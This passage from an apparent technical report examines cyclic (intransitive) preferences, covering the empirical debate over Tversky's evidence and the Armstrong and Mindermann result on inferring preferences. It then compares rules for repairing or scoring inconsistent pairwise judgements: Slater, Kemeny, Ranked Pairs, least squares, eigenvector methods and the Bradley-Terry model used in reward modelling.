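The adviser's case is a problem for Tversky's evidence, because he took participants to prefer whichever option they chose more than half the time. Those majority choices can form a cycle even if a person's order is consistent at every moment, because the order can change between choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of orders, with a different one possibly in force at each question. Any single order agrees with at most two of the three answers in a cycle. If the person's order varies, the shares must satisfy

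P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

and the same must hold for every other loop of three. The adviser's shares add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% fails with 2.1, although that person's majority choices look perfectly transitive. If the ratios in the running example were odds of choosing each option, the shares would be 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94. They add up to 2.41, so no mixture of orders could produce them.

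Very few real data sets failed. Six of Tversky's eight participants were outside the limits, but only one by more than chance could explain. Of 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people, 12 were outside the limits. Four of those were significantly outside, which is about what chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated Tversky's experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 people not selected for cyclic choices. One person failed significantly on two of the sets, and nobody else failed on any.

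Birnbaum replied that passing this test does not show that a person is transitive. Suppose someone goes through all three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds the answers are A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 all three answers are reversed. Every round is a cycle, but the three shares are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, so this person passes. To distinguish this person from the adviser, a researcher needs more than the shares and has to look at the complete set of answers in each round. Nobody saved Tversky's data in a form that would allow this.

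Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person draws a new order independently at every question. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds close together in time than in rounds further apart. People seem to keep an order for a while and make errors in applying it.

Even so, Birnbaum agreed that there was little evidence for the cycles Tversky claimed. When he and Gutierrez allowed for errors, they estimated that only about 1% of participants had a truly cyclic preference among the three gambles they analysed. Birnbaum (2010) also found that few people's choices fitted any version of the rule that ignores small differences. He suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real but arose because two discs with slightly different black areas looked the same.

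More recent work, however, suggests that some cycles are not caused by error. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times from two existing experiments. People usually decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, and those are the choices that errors most easily reverse. A cycle caused by error should therefore contain at least one slow choice. Of the cycles in participants' majority choices, 54% in one experiment and 90% in the other contained only fast choices. These were 11% and 14%, respectively, of all the cycles that could have occurred.

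This simple count does not rule out the adviser, who might choose the nearest place instantly every day and still produce a majority cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a stricter method that combines response times with choice frequencies, and they say it rules out mixtures of orders as well as every kind of random error. They still found a substantial share of genuine cycles, and they consider the debate settled. The most common pattern resembles that of Tversky's car buyer. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the option they started with.

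That confidence seems premature, because new analyses have often overturned the previous answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna that found cycles using both majority choices and the limit of 2. Birnbaum then argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain those cycles. Birnbaum's 1% also can't be compared directly with the 11% and 14%, because it is a share of people and they are shares of possible cycles. Stable individual cycles probably exist, but they are uncommon enough that a researcher who finds one should check for error and merged answers first.

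### A diagnostic sequence

The researcher first asks about every pair several times and keeps each round of answers separate. If the judge reverses 18% of answers by mistake, about two rounds in 20 should contain a given cycle through error alone. One participant in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment gave the same circular answers about four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculated that a result like this would occur less than 1% of the time if the participant answered each question from a ranking drawn independently from a mixture of rankings. He was still cautious, because the five gambles formed five sets of four in which such a pattern could have appeared.

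The researcher should then separate the answers by judge. If each judge has a consistent order, the cycle came from merging their answers. One judge's answers can be separated by occasion in the same way, so it helps to record the day, the setting and what the judge needed the option for. A cycle that appears only when Monday's answers are combined with Friday's has the same cause as the adviser's cycle.

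If a cycle persists within one judge and one setting, the researcher can ask about one attribute at a time: which job pays better, which is more interesting, and which is in the better place. A consistent order on every attribute suggests that the cycle comes from how the judge combines the attributes. The researcher can also widen the gaps between the options. If the cycle then disappears, as it did for some of Tversky's students, the judge was probably ignoring small differences. The researcher can also ask the judge to explain the answers, although most of Tversky's participants were confident that their choices were transitive.

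Some cycles will remain after all of this. The judge gives the same answers in the same setting, and no list of attributes tried so far explains them. The judge may be using an attribute that nobody has thought of, or the cycle may come from the options themselves, as when team A reliably beats team B, B beats C, and C beats A. Causes can also overlap, so removing the errors from a group's answers may leave a smaller cycle caused by disagreement.

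### Why behaviour cannot identify the mistake

Even a complete diagnosis depends on an assumption about which answers count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this assumption cannot be derived from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward function or the planner that produced them.

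For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict every action perfectly.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out three absurd ones, which are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. In the third, the person wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to include detailed facts about human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is more complicated,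 but do not prove it. They show that reversing both the wants and the planner in a reasonable explanation gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

The same problem appears in Birnbaum's method for estimating errors. Let p be the chance that a judge truly prefers A to B. The chance of choosing A both times is then

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e gives the same number. A judge who prefers A and makes errors 10% of the time therefore can't be distinguished by their choices from a judge who prefers B and makes errors 90% of the time. Birnbaum avoids this by assuming e is below one half, meaning that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, but it can't be established from the data.

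Other assumptions are easier to dispute. The first participant in Tversky's experiment may have wanted the best chance of winning and overlooked small differences in it, which would put e at the top. The same choices fit someone who wanted the largest prize and lost their nerve when the chances were far apart, which would put a at the top. The participant may also have made no mistake and really did prefer the gamble they chose in each pair, in which case there is nothing to repair.

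Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that decide between such accounts normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions. We could ask the judge which ones apply, but we would then also have to assume that the judge's explanation is right. In a second experiment by Tversky, on choosing between college applicants, a participant who saw that his choices formed a cycle said he must have made a mistake. After hearing how the rule that ignores small differences works, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

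## Repairing an order by overruling some judgements

A researcher who cannot tell which answers are mistakes can still adopt a general rule for overruling some of them. Statisticians and voting theorists have devised several rules that use pairwise judgements to rank the options, but not to measure how far apart they are. The rules differ mainly in the penalty they assign to overruling an answer.

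### Slater, Kemeny and Ranked Pairs

Slater's rule, which Patrick Slater proposed in 1961, chooses the order that overrules the fewest answers. Kemeny's rule, from the mathematician John Kemeny, adds up the strengths of the overruled answers and chooses the order with the smallest total. In the running example, the strengths are the base-2 logarithms 1, 2 and 4, and there are six possible orders:

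| Order | Answers overruled | Number | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 3 |
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 4 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | 5 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 | 6 |

Slater's rule therefore ends in the three-way tie found earlier. Kemeny's rule chooses B, C, A, at a cost of 1.

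Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman devised for elections in 1987, goes through the answers from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts C over A and then B over C. These give the order B, C, A, so it discards A over B. With three options and unequal strengths, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs agree, because both break a cycle at its weakest answer.

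Ranked Pairs makes it easy to explain to the judge why an answer was discarded, because a chain of answers that are at least as strong always implies the opposite. It works less well when the judge has only said which option is better, because all the strengths are then equal and the result depends on which answer the rule happens to discard. Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010) point out this ambiguity in *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs*.

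### One exponent connects the three rules

Aazami and Bray (2025), in *Ranked Pairs Minimizes the p-Norm as p → ∞*, showed that all three rules belong to one family. Each member chooses the order with the smallest cost, where

cost of an order = the sum of (strength)^p over the answers it overrules

When p is close to 0, every term is close to 1, so the sum is roughly the number of overruled answers, as in Slater's rule. When p is 1, the sum is Kemeny's total. If p is large enough and no two strengths are equal, each answer's term is larger than the terms of all weaker answers combined. The order with the smallest sum must then keep the strongest answer, then the next strongest if possible, and so on, which is how Ranked Pairs works.

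This family follows from a few assumptions about the cost of overruling an answer. Suppose the cost depends continuously on the answer's strength and never falls as the strength rises. Suppose also that multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Aazami and Bray prove that the cost must then be a power of the strength, apart from a constant factor.

A researcher who accepts these conditions only has to choose p, which determines how many weak answers it takes to outweigh a strong one. Overruling one answer of strength 3 counts as much as overruling 3^p answers of strength 1. That is one answer when p is 0, three when p is 1 and nine when p is 2.

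The choice makes little difference in the running example, where B, C, A is the cheapest order for every p above 0. It matters a great deal in one of Aazami and Bray's elections, with these margins of victory:

| Result | Margin |
|---|---|
| A over B | 11 |
| C over D | 9 |
| B over D | 7 |
| B over C | 5 |
| D over A | 3 |
| C over A | 1 |

Slater's rule gives B, C, D, A, which overrules only one result, but that result is the strongest of the six. Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C, D, which overrules the two weakest results. Their combined strength is 4, compared with 11 for the result Slater's rule overrules. Ranked Pairs gives the same order as Kemeny's rule, because it accepts the four strongest results and rejects the other two. At a p of about 0.39, where 11^p = 3^p + 1, A moves from last place to first with no change in the votes.

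The researcher also has to choose a scale for strength. Suppose an order must overrule either one answer of "16 times better" or two answers of "5 times better". On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the single answer has a strength of 4 and the pair totals about 4.6, so Kemeny's rule overrules the single answer. If the researcher adds the ratios instead, the totals are 16 and 10, and the rule overrules the pair. Slater's rule and Ranked Pairs give the same result on both scales, because Slater's rule uses only the number of answers overruled and Ranked Pairs uses only their order of strength.

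### Whether one firm answer should outweigh many weak ones

Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed a rule much like Ranked Pairs for patients with cancer of the larynx who had to choose between radiotherapy and surgery. To help them decide, the researchers asked them to compare outcomes in which a longer life came with worse speech. Each patient compared the same pairs several times, and the strength of a preference was the number of times the patient gave the same answer. The rule never overrules an answer that stayed the same every time. If such answers form a cycle, the rule stops and the researcher reconsiders the data, because the cycle may be genuine.

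An example with four options, W, X, Y and Z, shows why Maas and colleagues don't use Slater's rule. The judge compares every pair three times, chooses W over X and W over Y two times out of three, and always chooses X over Y, X over Z, Y over Z and Z over W. Slater's rule gives the order W, X, Y, Z, which overrules only Z over W, an answer the judge gave every time. Maas and colleagues instead get X, Y, Z, W, which overrules the two answers on which the judge wavered. Kemeny's rule gives the same order as theirs if we measure strength as wins minus losses, because those two answers have a combined strength of 2, while Z over W has a strength of 3.

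Accepting the strongest answers first can also give one answer too much weight. In another of their examples, a judge compares 101 options 11 times each and always puts 100 of them in the same order. The remaining option, W, beats the best of the hundred seven times out of 11 but loses to each of the other 99 by six to five. The rule accepts W's win before its losses, so it ranks W at the top. Kemeny's rule minimises the total margin overruled, so it puts W last, which overrules one margin of 3 instead of 99 margins of 1. In the exponent family, W reaches the top only when p is above about 4.2. Maas and colleagues call their own rule's result questionable, but they expect such cases to be rare.

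The rules usually agree on short lists. Maas and colleagues simulated judges whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which mistakes are more common between options with similar scores. Their rule found an order with the fewest possible reversals in at least 97% of cases with five or seven options, but in only about half with 15.

Giving priority to strong answers is risky if the judge states each strength only once. If the judge in the running example reversed the last answer by mistake, the intended order was A, B, C. Ranked Pairs can't choose that order, because it never overrules the strongest answer, and Kemeny's rule gives that order a penalty of 4. A single slip by one of the cancer patients could not have produced such a strong answer, because an answer counted as strong only if the patient repeated it.

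Adding near-copies of an option can also change which option wins. Suppose the running example contains three versions of A that differ only trivially, and the judge compares each of them with B and C as before. Putting B first, then C, then the versions of A now overrules three answers of strength 1. Putting C first, then the versions of A, then B overrules only one answer, of strength 2. Kemeny's rule therefore switches its winner from B to C, and Slater's rule, which previously gave a three-way tie, now picks C too. Ranked Pairs still puts B first. As Aazami and Bray note, Ranked Pairs satisfies a condition called clone invariance, which rules out such changes, and Kemeny's rule does not. A researcher who wants to use Kemeny's rule should therefore merge near-copies before asking any questions.

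### When Kemeny's order is the most likely one

Kemeny's rule also has a statistical justification, which began with Condorcet. He thought voters often disagree because some are mistaken, and he wanted to find the order most likely to be correct. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding it. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, adds that Condorcet got the wrong answer for more than three options, and gives the correct one.

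The argument assumes that there is one true order. Each voter picks the better of any two options with the same chance q, which is above one half, and every answer is independent of the rest. If an order agrees with s of the M individual answers, the chance of getting those answers when that order is true is proportional to

q^s × (1 − q)^(M − s)

Since q is greater than 1 − q, this number rises with s. The most likely order is therefore the one that agrees with the most individual answers, which is Kemeny's order.

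In Young's example, 60 voters judge which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar. They prefer more police to longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training to more police by 35 to 25. The order "sentences, training, police" agrees with 27 + 42 + 35 = 104 of the 180 answers. The next best, "police, sentences, training", agrees with 100. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the votes are (0.6/0.4)^4, or about 5, times as likely under the leading order as under the runner-up. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Kemeny's rule picks the order that agrees with the most answers, so it gives the same result in both cases and doesn't show that the second is nearly a toss-up.

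When some voters are more reliable than others, Young weights each vote by log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the voter is right. A voter who is right 90% of the time counts for about 5.4 voters who are right 60% of the time.

We can weight a single judge's answers in the same way if we know how reliable each one is. Suppose 2, 4 and 16 in the running example are the odds that each answer is correct. Each extra unit of Kemeny's cost then halves the likelihood of an order. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, B, C, A has a 51% chance of being the true order, and C, A, B is next with 25%. Treating these numbers as odds is a strong assumption, since a judge can be badly wrong about a large difference.

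The most likely order also need not begin with the option most likely to be best. Young points out that Borda's rule, which scores options by how often they beat others, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. For example, if the odds for B over C fall from 4:1 to 5:2, the order B, C, A is still the most likely, at 41%. But B has only a 44% chance of coming first, while C has a 49% chance, split between two fairly likely orders. A researcher who needs one winner should therefore not automatically take the top of Kemeny's order.

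If the errors are of a different kind, Kemeny's order may not be the most likely one. Birnbaum's estimates suggest that people make more mistakes when options are close, so answers about close options should have less weight. Weights do not help when a judge ignores small differences, as some of Tversky's participants seemed to do. Such a judge makes the same error every time, so repeating the questions only makes the wrong order look more certain. *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) treats votes as noisy perceptions of a correct outcome, so the most likely outcome depends on the model of the noise. Choosing Kemeny's rule on statistical grounds therefore means assuming that judges err in a particular way.

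There may also be no true order. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Young (1995) contrasts Condorcet's view of voting with that of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who treated voting as a way to combine people's different preferences and values. If the people in the crime example disagreed about what justice requires, Kemeny's order could still be a reasonable compromise, but it would not be an estimate of a true order.

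### How many best repairs there are

Finding Slater's or Kemeny's order can take a long time, mainly when there are many options. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Fifteen options have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, but good algorithms handle them easily because they don't check every order. The rule of Maas and colleagues avoids this difficulty for long lists too, because its number of steps grows only with about the fourth power of the number of options.

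*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends Slater's rule to incomplete answers. It represents each preference as an arrow between two options and allows pairs with no arrow or with arrows in both directions. An edit adds or removes one arrow, so reversing an answer takes two edits. The best repairs are the complete orders that need the fewest edits.

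The essay proves that another procedure gives exactly the same repairs. It removes the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle, then lists every order that fits the arrows left over. This works because every complete order of n options has the same number of arrows, n(n − 1)/2. Each arrow removed from the original answers must therefore be made up for by an added one, which gives

number of edits = 2 × (arrows removed) + n(n − 1)/2 − (arrows at the start)

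Only the number of arrows removed depends on the repair, so minimising it also minimises the edits.

Several repairs often tie for best. Across all possible graphs, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* finds an average of 2.6 best repairs for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. In samples of larger graphs, the average is about 18 for six options and 36 for seven.

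These averages are a poor guide to a judge who has answered every question, because they include graphs with many missing judgements. For example, a graph of three options with no arrows has six best repairs, because the judge has compared none of them. If we count only graphs with exactly one answer for every pair, the average is 1.5 best repairs for both three and four options. The average should be lower for real judges, whose answers are usually more consistent than random ones. Most of the ties in the essay's count therefore come from pairs with no answer or contradictory answers, which a researcher can often resolve by asking again.

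A best repair can also overturn judgements that were consistent among themselves. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to both C and D, and both C and D to A, but never compares C with D. Reversing A over B removes both cycles, while any other repair reverses at least two answers. The best repairs are therefore B > C > D > A and B > D > C > A, which both put B above A, even if that was the comparison the judge was surest about.

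The same can happen to larger groups. The essay's example is a person whose preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. With four or more options, every best repair can change the order within a consistent group, even though we might expect a repair to keep this person's order of the fruits. If a method guaranteed that each consistent group's order survived in at least one repair, the number of repairs it returned could grow exponentially with the number of options.

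If the judge prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, then every best repair ranks the whole group above the rest. Aazami and Bray prove the same for every p above 0 in their family, so cycles among the worst options can't lift any of them above an option in the group.

### Arrow's theorem

When several repairs tie, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests treating each as a vote and combining them with a voting rule. In the running example, Slater's tied orders match the rankings of the three voters in Condorcet's cycle, so a majority vote among the repairs brings back the original cycle.

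Arrow's theorem shows that no clever voting rule can remove every difficulty of this kind. Arrow proved in 1951 that when at least two people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a group ranking whatever rankings the people submit.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
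- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting on each pair fails to produce a ranking when there is a cycle. Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs always produce a ranking if there are no ties, but how they order two options can depend on answers about other options. This violates a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Condorcet had already complained about this kind of dependence in Borda's rule. In his example, which Young retells, voters prefer Peter to Paul by 41 to 40, and both men beat Jack. Borda's rule puts Paul first because he beats Jack by more than Peter does. Condorcet thought votes about Jack should not decide between Peter and Paul. Kemeny's rule follows the majority here, but it has the same fault when there is a cycle. In the running example it ranks B above A, but if we remove C, it ranks A above B, although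 the judge's answer about A and B has not changed.

However, Aazami and Bray show that removing the first or last option from an order in their family doesn't change the order of the rest. Only removing an option from the middle, like C here, can do that. According to Young, Kemeny's rule can even be derived from a slightly weaker version of the independence condition.

No rule can turn every set of answers into an order if it leaves consistent answers alone and decides the order of each pair only from the answer about that pair. Any single answer can be part of a consistent set, so such a rule must always follow it. It must then follow all three answers in a cycle, and the result is not an order. This conclusion is similar to Arrow's theorem, which does not apply directly to one judge who answers each question once, because those answers are not a set of rankings.

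Arrow's theorem does apply when one person's judgements come from several rankings, as with the three jobs compared earlier on pay, interest and location. If the researcher uses only the ranking of the jobs on each attribute, the attributes take the place of voters, and the person who always decides by pay has made pay a dictator. Adding up weighted scores avoids this problem because scores contain information that rankings leave out. The order of two jobs then depends only on their own scores, and no attribute has to be a dictator.

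The theorem also applies to any rule that merges the academic adviser's daily rankings into one order, with each day's ranking treated as a separate voter's. If the rankings differ only because of random error, breaking the independence condition is much easier to defend. If a judge usually prefers B to C and C to A, that is evidence that the judge prefers B to A, and a good estimate should use it. But when voters want different things, the same step lets their opinions about C decide whether A or B ranks higher.

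Anyone who needs a complete order therefore has to decide which kind of loss is easiest to accept:

| Rule | Result in the running example | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | Three-way tie | As many answers as possible | Any difference between firm and weak answers, and often a single result |
| Kemeny | B, C, A | As much total strength as possible | Strong answers that conflict with enough weak ones, and a winner that near-copies cannot change |
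| Ranked Pairs | B, C, A | The strongest answers, and a winner that near-copies cannot change | Any number of weaker answers, and the chance to correct a slip in the strongest one |
| Maas and colleagues | No order if the judge gives the same three answers every time | Every answer that never varies | The guarantee of a result |

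## Fitting numerical values to inconsistent judgements

A ranking shows which options are better but not by how much. Someone who has to divide money among the options, or weigh a small chance of one against the certainty of another, also needs scores. Scoring methods adjust many answers at once instead of overruling a few and keeping the rest. In the running example, the most common scoring method puts C first, while Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs put B first.

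### Least squares

Least squares chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the judge's logarithms. If y(i,j) is the logarithm for option i over option j, and s(i) is the score of option i, the method minimises

the sum of [y(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]² over all pairs

At the minimum, a small change in a single score can't reduce this sum, so the errors on each option's comparisons must add up to 0. For option i among n options, this means

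the sum of y(i,j) over all j = n × s(i) − the sum of all the scores

Only differences between scores matter, so we can choose scores that sum to 0. Each score is then the average of the option's row, counting a 0 for the comparison of the option with itself:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |

C comes first, worth about 1.26 times B and 3.2 times A. On the original ratios, the same calculation is the geometric mean of each row. Hirani and colleagues trace the idea to Leake, who used it in 1976 to rank football teams.

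C wins even though the fitted scores contradict two of the judge's three answers, A over B and B over C. Any repair of this cycle needs corrections that sum to 7. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared corrections, so it favours several small corrections over one large one. A single correction of 7 gives a sum of 49, while three corrections of 7/3 give about 16. Least squares therefore takes 7/3 off every answer, which reverses the answers of 1 and 2 but not the answer of 4. If we minimised the plain sum of the corrections instead, every way of dividing the 7 would give the same total, and the three options could finish in several different orders.

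Least squares gives the most likely scores if the errors in the logarithms are independent and normally distributed with the same spread for every pair. Moss's regression on the research valuations uses the same idea. Averaging does not remove a bias shared by many answers, and a single large mistake can badly distort the scores. If the judge accidentally reversed the last answer, the intended order A, B, C becomes C, B, A.

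Here too, adding a near-copy of an option can change the ranking. If the judge compares two almost identical versions of B with A and C and gives the same answers as before, both versions score 0.25, C scores 0 and A scores −0.5, so the two versions of B replace C in first place.

When some comparisons are missing, the scores are no longer simple row averages, but the errors on each option's comparisons must still add up to 0. The judge compared option D, from the start of this report, only with B and called it twice as good. The error on that single comparison must therefore be 0, so D's score is exactly 1 above B's, or 1.33. That makes D worth about 5 times A, between the factor of 1 from the route through B alone and the factor of 128 from the route through B and C. Least squares gives the shorter route twice the weight of the longer one. It also ranks D above every option in the cycle,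 based on one answer that no other comparison checks.

### The score part and the cyclic part

Least squares also measures what it leaves out. It splits each logarithm into a score part, which the differences between scores reproduce, and a cyclic part, which circulates round loops:

| Answer | Logarithm | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1.33 | 2.33 |
| B over C | 2 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
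| C over A | 4 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Sum of squares | 21 | 4.67 | 16.33 |

The cyclic part favours no option overall. A gains 2.33 against B and loses 2.33 against C, and the gains and losses of B and C cancel in the same way. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their sums of squares add up to the total of 21, of which the cyclic part accounts for 16.33, or 78%. Jiang and colleagues named the method HodgeRank after Hodge theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such splits.

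That percentage should be compared with what noise alone would produce, which depends on the number of options. Scores for n options can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and the cyclic part can vary in (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. If the answers were pure noise with the same spread on every pair, the cyclic share would average one third for three options and 91/105, or 87%, for 15 options. A cyclic share of 78% is therefore high for three options but lower than noise alone usually produces for 15.

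If the judge has compared every pair, loops of three comparisons contain all the information about the cyclic part. If some comparisons are missing, there may be longer loops that cannot be broken down into loops of three. For example, a judge might compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. These four answers can conflict even though no three of them form a loop. Hirani and colleagues describe a second least-squares calculation that separates these global conflicts from local ones within triples. A researcher can check a local conflict by asking three questions again, but must examine a whole chain of answers to find the source of a global one.

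### Two eigenvector methods

Saaty's principal eigenvector works with the original ratios instead of their logarithms. It gives option i a weight w(i) that satisfies

λ × w(i) = the sum of (ratio of i to j) × w(j) over all j

where λ is the principal eigenvalue from his consistency index. One can find the weights by starting with equal ones. Each option's new weight is the sum of its ratios against the others, with each ratio multiplied by the other option's current weight. Repeating this eventually stops changing the proportions. A large win over a highly weighted option therefore counts for more than the same win over a poor one.

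The tropical eigenvector, which Elsner and van den Driessche proposed, uses logarithms and replaces the sum with a maximum:

λ + m(i) = the largest value of y(i,j) + m(j) over all j

Here λ is the largest average logarithm round any loop. In the running example it is 7/3, from the loop of A, B and C. Tran explains that no set of scores can make the largest single error smaller than λ, and that the tropical eigenvector is one of the sets that reach this minimum. Least squares instead minimises the sum of the squared errors.

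Tran shows that with three options, all three methods always give the same scores, because the cyclic part has the same size on every pair and cannot raise one option's score more than another's. Here they all give C a score of 0.67, B 0.33 and A −1, once we convert Saaty's weights to logarithms.

### A fourth option

The methods can separate as soon as there is a fourth option. Suppose the judge keeps the original three answers and compares a new option, E, with all three. E is as good as A, B is worth 2 times E, and E is worth 2 times C. The scores below are base-2 logarithms that sum to 0 in each row:

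| Method | A | B | C | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | B, C, E, A |
| Principal eigenvector | −0.77 | 0.46 | 0.73 | −0.42 | C, B, E, A |
| Tropical eigenvector | −0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.50 | C, B, E, A |

Least squares now ranks B first, at about 1.2 times C, while Saaty's method ranks C first, at about 1.2 times B. In least squares, B gains from being judged better than E and C loses from being judged worse, which is enough to reverse their order. Saaty's method adds ratios instead of logarithms, so the comparison with A, which the judge put at 16, supplies about 80% of the sum that determines C's weight.

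For the tropical eigenvector, the loop of A, B and C is still the worst, and the answers about E do not change the scores of those three relative to each other. E's own score is partly arbitrary, because any score from 0.33 above A to 0.67 above C gives the same worst error. Some of these scores would put E first, but the tropical eigenvector uses the lowest, which puts E third.

Saaty's order also depends on how widely a judge spreads the numbers. If we replace every ratio in this example with its fourth root, so that 16 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 1.41, his method puts B first as well. The orders from the other two methods do not change, because taking fourth roots divides every logarithm by four. Under Saaty's method, two judges with the same pattern of preferences could therefore get different winners just because one of them uses larger numbers. Tran conjectured from simulations that Saaty's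 order always approaches the least-squares order as the ratios shrink towards 1. This is plausible, because averaging ratios close to 1 is almost the same as averaging their logarithms.

### Why the methods can be made to disagree completely

Tran's theorem covers these three methods. For any two of them and any two rankings of the same four or more options, some set of judgements gives one ranking under the first method and the other under the second, even if the rankings are exact opposites.

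The option E example is enough to show how the proof works for least squares and the tropical eigenvector. First remove the score part from the six answers. The cyclic parts that remain are

A over B 2.25, B over C 1.75, C over A 3, A over E 0.75, B over E 0.5, E over C 1.25

Each option's entries cancel out, so least squares gives a four-way tie. The tropical eigenvector depends on the largest entries rather than on averages, so it gives the order C, B, A, E, with adjacent options at least 0.08 apart.

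We now add a very small score part that favours the opposite order, with 0.06 for E, 0.04 for A, 0.02 for B and 0 for C. The least squares ranking depends only on the score part, so it is E, A, B, C. The tropical scores change by the same amounts, which are too small to close the gaps between them, so the tropical order is still C, B, A, E. The two methods now order every pair differently, although we changed no ratio by more than about 4%. By choosing other small scores and relabelling the options, we could produce any two orders.

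Raising every ratio to higher and higher powers extends the result to Saaty's method, because the least-squares order stays the same and Saaty's order eventually matches the tropical one. To compare Saaty's method with the tropical eigenvector, Tran constructs a separate set of answers in which the tropical scores tie but Saaty's weights don't.

The proof uses unusual answers, whose cyclic part is much larger than the differences between scores. Its step of raising ratios to a power can also require absurd answers. In a four-item example in the same paper, Saaty's method gives the same order as the tropical method only when the ratios are raised to about the 30th power, which would turn a ratio of 1.57 into roughly 750,000. Tran leaves open how often the methods disagree on realistic data, but expects disagreement to arise most easily when the judge has no strong preferences and makes large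 errors.

The methods can disagree even when the answers aren't obviously bad. In the same four-item example, no answer gives a ratio above 1.57, and the answers pass Saaty's test for consistency. Yet least squares and Saaty's method both rank the items 3, 4, 1, 2, while the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The tropical scores all lie within about 3% of one another, however, so anyone who looked at them would treat the items as nearly tied.

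*On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) proves a limit on how much the two most popular methods, Saaty's and the geometric mean, can disagree. The limit depends on f, the factor between the direct and indirect answers in the triple where they differ most. If both sets of weights sum to 1, an option's weights under the two methods differ by a factor of at most f². If f is 1.2, the larger weight is at most 44% above the smaller. In the running example f is 128, so the limit is 16,384, although the two methods give identical weights. This contradicts the paper's remark that the two sets of weights cannot be identical when the answers are inconsistent.

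Kułakowski and colleagues then generated 901,000 sets of answers by multiplying consistent ratios by random factors, in 901 steps from no disturbance up to a factor of 10. The gap between the methods grew with inconsistency but stayed far below the theoretical limit. This supports their claim that the choice of method matters little when inconsistency is low. However, they compared only the weights, not the order of the options. When two options are close, a difference of a few per cent can change which ranks first, so a researcher who must pick one option should run both methods and check whether they rank the same option first.

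### The Bradley-Terry fit

The Bradley-Terry model suits answers that say only which option is better, especially when many people judge the same pair. Its formula for the chance that a judge prefers option i to option j is

1/(1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

A researcher fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed answers most likely. At these scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the win count plays the same role as the row average in least squares.

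This is also the usual way to learn a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred one higher. The developers can then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the foundational preference model for this training, and notes that people violate its assumptions by switching attributes and by disagreeing with one another.

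Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fit returns when no scores can reproduce the data. Suppose people prefer i to j in a share p of comparisons and the model predicts a share q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two shares are:

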